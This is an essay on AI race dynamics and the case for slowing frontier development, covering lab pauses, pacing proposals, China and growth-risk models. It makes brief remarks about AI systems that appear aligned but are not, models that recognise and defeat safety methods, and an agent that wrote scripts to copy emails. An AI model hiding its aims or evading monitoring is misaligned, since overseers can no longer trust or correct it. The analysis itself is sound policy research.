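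Competitive pressure may explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why some ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), suggests that companies may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Limiting every company's computing power is not always the safest policy, however. With few companies in the race, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

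In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the prize matters. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed the common rule most profitable for the three together, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

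The difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and hopes to take the prize from the others. As a result, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that 0.083. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but counted all the danger they added, it would fall to 33 percent.

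The importance of the prize is partly built into these results. Gan assumed that labs would spend half their computing power on research, then made the contest as decisive as it had to be to produce that behaviour. The 75 percent risk is also someone else's judgement, borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 25 percent, the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. Below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. (Those surveys did not ask about a world that had already entered a very fast race, where the risk should be higher.)

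Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, but their teams learn how far ahead a rival is, while Gan's labs obtain the rival's discoveries, so nobody can get ahead. The practical obstacles are large, because labs would keep some research private and findings would reach foreign competitors and people who want to misuse them.

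In both market models, restraint by one company can help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's baseline, when one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

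### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is much like the behavior of the leader in the public-information race, which takes only as much care as its lead allows.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced the company to pause training. The Associated Press reported another training pause in September. That month OpenAI also shelved Astra's successor after it did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*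 (2026).

The race models leave out such pauses because the only accident in them is a catastrophe that everyone shares. Real companies also have smaller accidents, which can drive away customers and prompt investigations, so they have a selfish reason to fix whatever caused the last one. They have a weaker reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people. OpenAI's development did not stop for long, and by December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

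Anthropic's decision of 30 November is harder to explain with the models, because Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which it will extend if safety work is behind. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A CNN report carried by Scripps News says the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

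The share price rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. If investors had thought the delay would make Anthropic lose the race, the price should have fallen. But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that it had dipped below its $83 offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, which alarmed security experts, might also have excited investors. Or investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Research continued during the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

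Being careful may also help a company compete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and customers, so other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take more interest in that practice. In the payoff table, this would reduce the gain from speeding up. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI faster.

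The known pauses of 2026 show that competition does not make every pause impossible. They don't refute the sixth premise, because they lasted weeks and there is no sign that any company lost ground to competitors as a result. Refuting it would require a company to hold back long enough to fall behind.

### Comparing the pacing proposals

| Proposal | Date | What it would slow | How it would bind developers |
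|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letter | 28 July | Nothing yet | It would not |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nothing | Voluntary promises |
| Pachocki's common limits | 22 November | Development beyond an agreed level of capability | Agreement between developers |
| Amodei's waiting period | 30 November | The use of new models to improve later ones | Law |

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed the open letter. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary. The request is modest, but any of the stronger proposals would need such tools.

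In the White House accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because labs would offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The model can't predict how well the audits would work.

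Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick between two equally likely options. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI saw transformative hacking and mathematical abilities emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

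The measure has a serious gap because it covers only the first stage of training, and companies now get much of their progress from later stages. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score could have missed all of that growth. Scores also depend on the text a company uses for the test. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he has not specified the safety milestone or who would verify it. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry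 limits on AI development*, adds that there is no first limit or starting date.

OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its scores shows competitors where it stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing this information could make the race more dangerous unless the companies also agree on limits.

Amodei's proposal is more concrete. It sets a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, and targets the feedback that could make AI research accelerate itself. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models. Legislators would have to define that term, or companies could avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to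 driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

The earlier paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to enforce a pause after a model fails a safety evaluation: public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and law. Pachocki's proposal is closest to an agreement between developers, and Amodei's is closest to law. Agreements between competitors can break competition law, and Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

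The other difficulty is that if all developers slow down equally, one that secretly speeds up still gains an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with nearly the same access as employees, which would help detect cheating. According to thezvi, they have not yet provided the full access they promised.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

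A rule that bound only American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so the survival of the free world is at stake. Amodei also opposes a halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), argues for training smarter models quickly because people will need them to defend against other AI, but he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

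The objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if China lost no time, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A two-year delay would leave China a year or more ahead.

One reply is to slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows, and to protect that lead in other ways. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures to stop competitors from training on American models' answers without permission. Chinese companies might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to copy. thezvi thinks the effective American lead is larger than Amodei believes, partly because he doubts that China would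 push the frontier much further if it caught up.

Lifland thinks this isn't enough. In his view, making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. One objection is that a pause would let China catch up before the talks finished, weakening America's bargaining position.

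Whether racing is the better choice for the United States depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that at full speed the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning, and that whichever country wins has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Slowing down cuts the American chance of winning to 70 percent and the risk from an American system to 10 percent, while the risk from a Chinese system stays at 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues value winning safely at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, so a higher e means a worse defeat. Racing is then worth 0.80 − 0.08e to the United States and slowing down is worth 0.87 − 0.24e, which makes slowing down better if e is below about 0.44. These invented numbers favor racing for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, and slowing down for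 someone who thinks it would be a serious but survivable defeat.

An agreement could avoid this choice. If both governments believe the risk is high enough, they are in a stag hunt, in which each would rather stop than build alone if the other stops too. Each would still need to verify that the other had stopped, which is difficult when much of the work takes place inside data centres. So far they have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but does not limit AI development.

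A reliable agreement with China would answer only one of Amodei's objections to a pause. He also points to AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries and companies joined. If Amodei would still refuse, his disagreement with those who want to stop is mainly about how dangerous AI is.

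## Does faster development raise the total risk, or only bring it forward?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that if dangerous technology already exists, faster progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Most arguments for slowing AI down instead assume that slower development would be safer. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor who argues for racing to superintelligence.

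This objection is hard to dismiss because someone can accept that AI is improving fast, that it makes accidents and attacks more likely, and that governments are falling behind, and still think that slowing down would be a mistake. The six premises alone are not enough to answer it.

### Why it might be safer to hurry

State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, carry some chance of war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model contains only state risk, and its hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels, so moving through every level twice as fast halves the total.

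Suppose the world has to pass through three levels of technology, with hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent a year, before it reaches one that is completely safe. At 50 years per level, the cumulative hazard is 0.25, which means a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. At 25 years per level, the chance is 12 percent. Over the first 50 years alone, however, the chance is higher in the fast world (9.5 percent) than in the slow one (4.9 percent), because the fast world reaches the dangerous middle level sooner. Evidence that AI is raising the hazard now is therefore not enough to show that it is raising the total risk.

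If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain in the end at any speed, so going faster can't make it more likely. Stopping forever wouldn't prevent it either, because the yearly hazard would stay at its current level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repeats one of them would end in catastrophe.

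### Why wealth might make people safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model supplies one by adding a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If technology is at level A and society consumes a share x of what it could, the hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β.

Here α is how quickly new technology adds danger, and β is how strongly restraint reduces it. While a society is poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner adopts every new technology and the hazard rises. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and a catastrophe would destroy more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, whose name is also used for the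 similar idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

Faster growth then helps because the world spends less time at each dangerous level and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Even expecting a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now.

Two conditions have to hold. First, β must be larger than α, so that a society that spent all its growth on safety could lower the hazard without consuming less than before. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as consumption grows, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Most of the evidence they cite puts γ above 1. If γ is 1 or below, the planner never buys enough safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

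In their main simulation, γ is 1.5 and the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The simulation also shows that whether stopping is safer depends on the time period considered. If people stopped all progress and the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the total risk would take about 430 years to reach the 35 percent that comes with continuing. If the hazard today were 0.01 percent, it would take about 4,300 years. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the coming peak is very high. That objection can be right if one cares mainly about the next few centuries, but stopping forever is still the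 worse choice if every future generation counts equally.

The numbers are illustrative, and the shape of the curve is an assumption. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which examines an earlier version of the model, calls the model's hazard equation "a vast simplification" with little empirical evidence to support it. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in an early draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

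### When the result fails

The result applies only when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together. Slowing frontier AI is different because vaccine research and economic growth could continue, though probably with less help from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. Bostrom proposed this approach, called differential development, and their model is not evidence against it.

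The result can also fail if safety improves at a pace that does not depend on how fast the dangerous technology advances. In one example, the annual hazard starts at 1 percent, and after t years the technology has multiplied it by (1 + t)^k while protection has divided it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.8 percent over a century and only 2 percent over all time. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the chance is about 17 percent over a century and 100 percent over all time.

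Institutions largely determine which of these pictures fits AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who responds to danger promptly and takes into account all the harm it could cause. They say that slowing down could lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. But the fifth and sixth premises describe that kind of failure, since governments respond late and each company in a race bears only part of the danger it creates. If those premises are right, much of the second argument for speed fails, although the argument about spending less time in danger still holds.

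They also warn against reading their work as a case for deregulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner, so a government that used the model to justify removing safeguards would lose much of that benefit.

### When speed makes each step more dangerous

Transition risk comes from the step to a new level of technology, such as training a model with new abilities. If every step has a fixed chance of disaster, taking the same steps faster brings the risk forward without raising the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute the assumption of a fixed chance per step to two models by the economist Charles Jones. One of them treats invention as Russian roulette, where the total risk depends on the number of shots, however quickly they are fired.

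AI development may not work this way. A company that trains models twice as fast has less time to learn from one before it starts the next, and may test each less carefully. An invented example shows how much this matters. Let v be the speed of development, with today's speed equal to 1, and let the cumulative hazard be

H(v) = 0.1/v + 0.05 × v^b.

The 0.1/v term is state risk, which shrinks as speed reduces the time people spend in danger. The rest is transition risk, where b sets how much speed increases the danger of each step. At b = 0 speed has no effect on that danger, and at b = 1 doubling the speed doubles it.

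| Speed | H if b = 0 | H if b = 1 | H if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.4 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.825 |

With b = 0, faster development is always safer. With b = 1, the safest speed is about 1.4 times today's. Doubling today's speed leaves the chance of catastrophe at 14 percent, and quadrupling it raises the chance to 20 percent. With b = 2, today's speed is already the safest.

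A small increase from today's speed lowers H only if the state risk is larger than b times the transition risk. The example has twice as much state risk as transition risk, which favours speed. Suppose instead that the state risk from existing dangers is 0.01 and the transition risk from new steps is 0.14, with b = 1. The total at today's speed is still 0.15, but slowing to the safest speed, about a quarter of today's, would halve it. Two people could therefore agree on the present level of risk but disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, because one is more worried about existing weapons and the other about future AI models.

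Good policy weakens the case for slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when a planner is already spending on safety, a brief acceleration can lower transition risk as long as b is below β/(γ − 1). If β = 2 and γ = 3, b must be below 1. Risk can fall because faster progress prompts the planner to spend more on safety, and in the model each safety measure protects against every experiment under way at the time. Testing wastewater for new diseases works this way, since it costs the same however many laboratories might have an accident, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Checking a new AI model seems closer to protective equipment, since each model needs its own tests, though better testing methods would help with all of them.

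*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, takes the paper to show that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, and tells executives that risk "is outrun". But the passage it quotes also says that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, and that the safest rate is then finite in some cases. A positive safest rate rules out stopping forever as the safest choice, but it doesn't establish whether AI development today is above or below that rate. Since every speed in the table is positive, it also doesn't establish which of them is safest.

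### What AI could protect against

Slowing AI would also delay whatever protection it can offer. AI might help people design vaccines sooner, detect outbreaks or find the software flaws that attackers would use. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that the rest of society would stay the same if a technology were paused. People would still face pandemics and wars, so a pause exchanges some risks for others. The post says it is open to debate whether pausing would be more dangerous than continuing.

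The risk added by delay is easy to calculate from assumed figures. Suppose pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers unrelated to AI pose a total existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, and that advanced AI would halve it. Each year of delay then adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, and ten years add about 0.5. A ten-year delay would still lower total existential risk if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10 percent to 9.

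Natural disasters hardly affect this calculation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's natural extinction hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. Even if AI removed all of that hazard, delaying AI by ten years would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. For faster development to lower the total risk, it would have to do so mainly by reducing dangers that people create, and AI may also increase some of these, such as engineered viruses.

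The answer changes for catastrophes that humanity would survive, because they are much more common. If a pandemic that killed 10 million people had a 2 percent chance of occurring each year and AI halved that chance, each year of delay would add one percentage point to the risk. Someone who wants to prevent the next Covid-19 therefore has a stronger reason to speed up AI development than someone who worries only about extinction.

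However, much of this protection may be possible without the next frontier model. During a pause in training, people could still use existing models for vaccine research and build specialised tools. They would lose only the extra protection that newer general-purpose models would have provided.

### What a month of delay is worth

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year halt adds about 0.01 to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. If people learn nothing during the halt, it only adds risk. But if they used the ten years to find ways of cutting all later hazard by just 2.3 percent, they would offset the increase. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much safer people can make later technology during it.

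Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around that question. It covers the same period of rapid progress as Gan's racing model. An AI lab divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against the current model and all later ones. At capability level F, the monthly hazard is

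[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state risk of running a model at that level, k is the transition risk of each further gain in capability, and the final factor is the fraction of the hazard that remains with safety knowledge S. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Because transition risk per unit of time is proportional to speed, each gain is equally dangerous at any pace, as when b = 0 in the earlier example.

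A one-month pause reduces total hazard by m × A − w, where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of running the current model while waiting. In Gan's example, as in the racing model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At the start, a one-month pause removes about 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

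On these figures, an early pause would still lower total risk if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive, provided development afterwards followed the same path. The existing dangers that Trammell and Aschenbrenner worry about would make little difference to this result, because a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds less than 0.0001 to the total risk for each month of waiting. Their case against delay is strong when progress itself brings safety and researchers learn nothing during a pause, but a little useful safety research is enough to overturn it.

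The timing of a pause matters because, at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A pause near the end would leave a dangerous model running and little future hazard to reduce, so with the usual level of safety research, a month of delay reduces total risk only if it begins by month 15.9. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, that cutoff moves to month 16.7.

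A 12-month pause of that kind at the start, followed by the original development path, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Delaying the pause until there are better models to study helps only under certain conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so the timing makes little difference even in this case.

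If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. Rules that limit the lab to about 8 percent of its computing power for capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's example, a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even with no safety progress, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This result depends on b being 0. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the same burst of speed could make the pause harmful overall, a danger that researchers call a compute overhang.

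### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Governments may want to promise both safety and speed. Gan studies a regulator that sets a risk ceiling on the monthly hazard and a development deadline for each advance. The deadline represents the pressure from a rival country that would otherwise catch up. In the example, the ceiling is 4.92 percent a month across three companies, or about 1.6 percent each, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late.

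Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is:

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
2. If the lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
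3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. The work still fits if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, but not if its productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed value. Below that, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that works at 69 percent productivity. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Since computing power has quadrupled by then, the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full speed in the original example. Gan does not know whether any plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

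Under the plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two and a half years. A real company would have no revenue from its models during that time, and somebody else would have to pay for its computers. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of preparation would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. This shorter plan would also leave an 8 percent risk.

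The 75 percent figure is again the judgement of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who also thought that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated those rules as equivalent to a year's pause, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that cut. The fall to 8 percent therefore depends on the forecasters' optimism about safety research and provides no independent support for it. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and every hazard shrank in proportion, the same plan would leave a risk of about 0.6 percent.

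A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plan's total is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly, though the regulator would face the same problem with the deadline.

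The model assumes that the lab obeys the rules, that a regulator can measure the hazard and that the danger ends when the final AI model arrives safely. It represents the rival only as a date. These simplifications mostly favour regulation, so the model is better evidence that certain promises are impossible to keep than that a real regulator could keep the others.

### How productive is safety research?

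Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He may be right, but a regulator can't quantify that effect.

OpenAI found a hundredfold improvement when it reran its hacking test, which looks encouraging because Gan's ceiling would require a 57-fold reduction in the hazard. But that test covered one kind of behaviour, and a catastrophe might come from behaviour that nobody has tested. Safety measures can also have side effects, as OpenAI suspects happened with the agent that wrote scripts for copying emails.

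How long the knowledge lasts also matters. A method that controls today's models may fail on a model that can recognise it. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless as capability rises, Gan's plan no longer works at the assumed productivity. Researchers therefore have reason to test safety methods on several generations of models, since a large improvement on one model is weak evidence of improvement on the next.

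AI companies hope to solve the problem by having AI do the safety research. Anthropic has tried this with what it calls automated alignment researchers. Such systems could run many experiments at once, and are probably most useful where a program can score the results. Alignment results are often hard to score reliably, because a model may appear to have the right aims when it doesn't. Safety research also includes designing tests of AI, and METR got no useful designs from the models it tried.

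More research also does not produce proportionally more safety. In Gan's model, half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power that safety research gets. Ten times as much computing power would therefore speed up learning only about twofold, and 20 times as much would speed it up 2.7-fold. These figures are also assumptions. AI that produced better ideas, and not just more experiments, could speed up learning by more than this.

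A useful study would apply a safety method to one model, measure how much it reduced several kinds of dangerous behaviour, then repeat the measurements on a stronger model without changing the method. That would show how quickly the protection weakens as models get stronger. It would not measure the chance of catastrophe, but it would give a regulator some evidence about the number both promises depend on.

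### How much risk can growth justify?

AI could make people much richer and healthier, and some would accept a chance of disaster in return. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how large a chance is acceptable. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, he finds that people with a typical aversion to risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI for economic benefits alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

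The reason is again γ. Suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, close to an American estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. A society can keep its present income or take a gamble that either makes everyone permanently richer or kills everyone. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the society should accept if it counts only wellbeing.

| γ | Ten times richer | A million times richer |
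|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 percent | 73 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | 17 percent |
| 3 | 9 percent | 9 percent |

Enough money can justify almost any risk when γ is 1, but when γ is 2, no amount can justify a risk above 17 percent, because extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing to wellbeing. The example is invented and very crude. The only harm it includes from everyone dying is the lost wellbeing of people alive today, so anyone who also counts future generations should accept much less risk.

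Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. If the gamble doubled everyone's lifespan without making anyone richer, a society that valued each extra year equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction, whatever the value of γ. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, so the case for taking large risks depends more on medicine than on economic growth. That case also favours people alive now, particularly the old, who would gain most from getting the medicine soon.

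The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) compare possible outcomes after AI takes over the economy, from abundance under a friendly system to human extinction. They conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases it would be better never to build such a system. On the figures in the example above, removing a 1 percent chance of extinction would be worth permanently giving up almost 5 percent of consumption. Their answer depends mainly on which outcomes are possible and how likely each is, so someone who thought a friendly system was nearly certain could accept their method and still want to build one.

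*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a technology whose danger nobody knows at first. More of the technology is better if it proves beneficial and worse if it proves harmful. Developers in the model are more willing to take risks than the regulator, so they would push ahead on weaker evidence. Gan reports the main result, which is that a speed limit that adapts as people learn gives the best guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how that learning will happen. This favours caution partly because the regulator judges each rule by its worst case. A regulator willing to rely on a best guess about how quickly the dangers will become clear might choose a different limit.

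## Why do critics think the case is overstated?

Some critics think the argument about AI risk relies on its worst case, extinction, which a regulator could use to justify almost any restriction. Some of these critics accept that AI is improving quickly but expect its effects to arrive slowly enough for people to adapt. Others object to the estimated probabilities of catastrophe, the motives of those who quote them, or the downsides of caution.

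### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that better AI methods change little until somebody turns them into products and organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Even improving the product takes years where mistakes could cause serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast they could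 practise on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument would hold even if self-improvement made AI methods advance arbitrarily fast, because in their view both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they suggest that people who moved towards their position because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it.

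Surveys of adoption mostly support the critics. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* cites a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research in which 80 percent of firms said AI was having no impact on their productivity or employment. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the spread of AI "sort of surprisingly slow". A PwC survey cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* found that 14 percent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 percent used agents.

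The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, it would take more than another four and a half years to reach half. McKinsey's survey from the same month shows faster growth among large companies, with 40 percent of those earning over $1 billion scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But well under half of the companies surveyed reported any effect on profits. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the whole pattern so ordinary that it is boring.

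However, several of the harms in the argument don't depend on wide adoption. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. The hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations didn't need their targets to have adopted AI. AI research also has few of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere, and developers have been quick to automate their own work.

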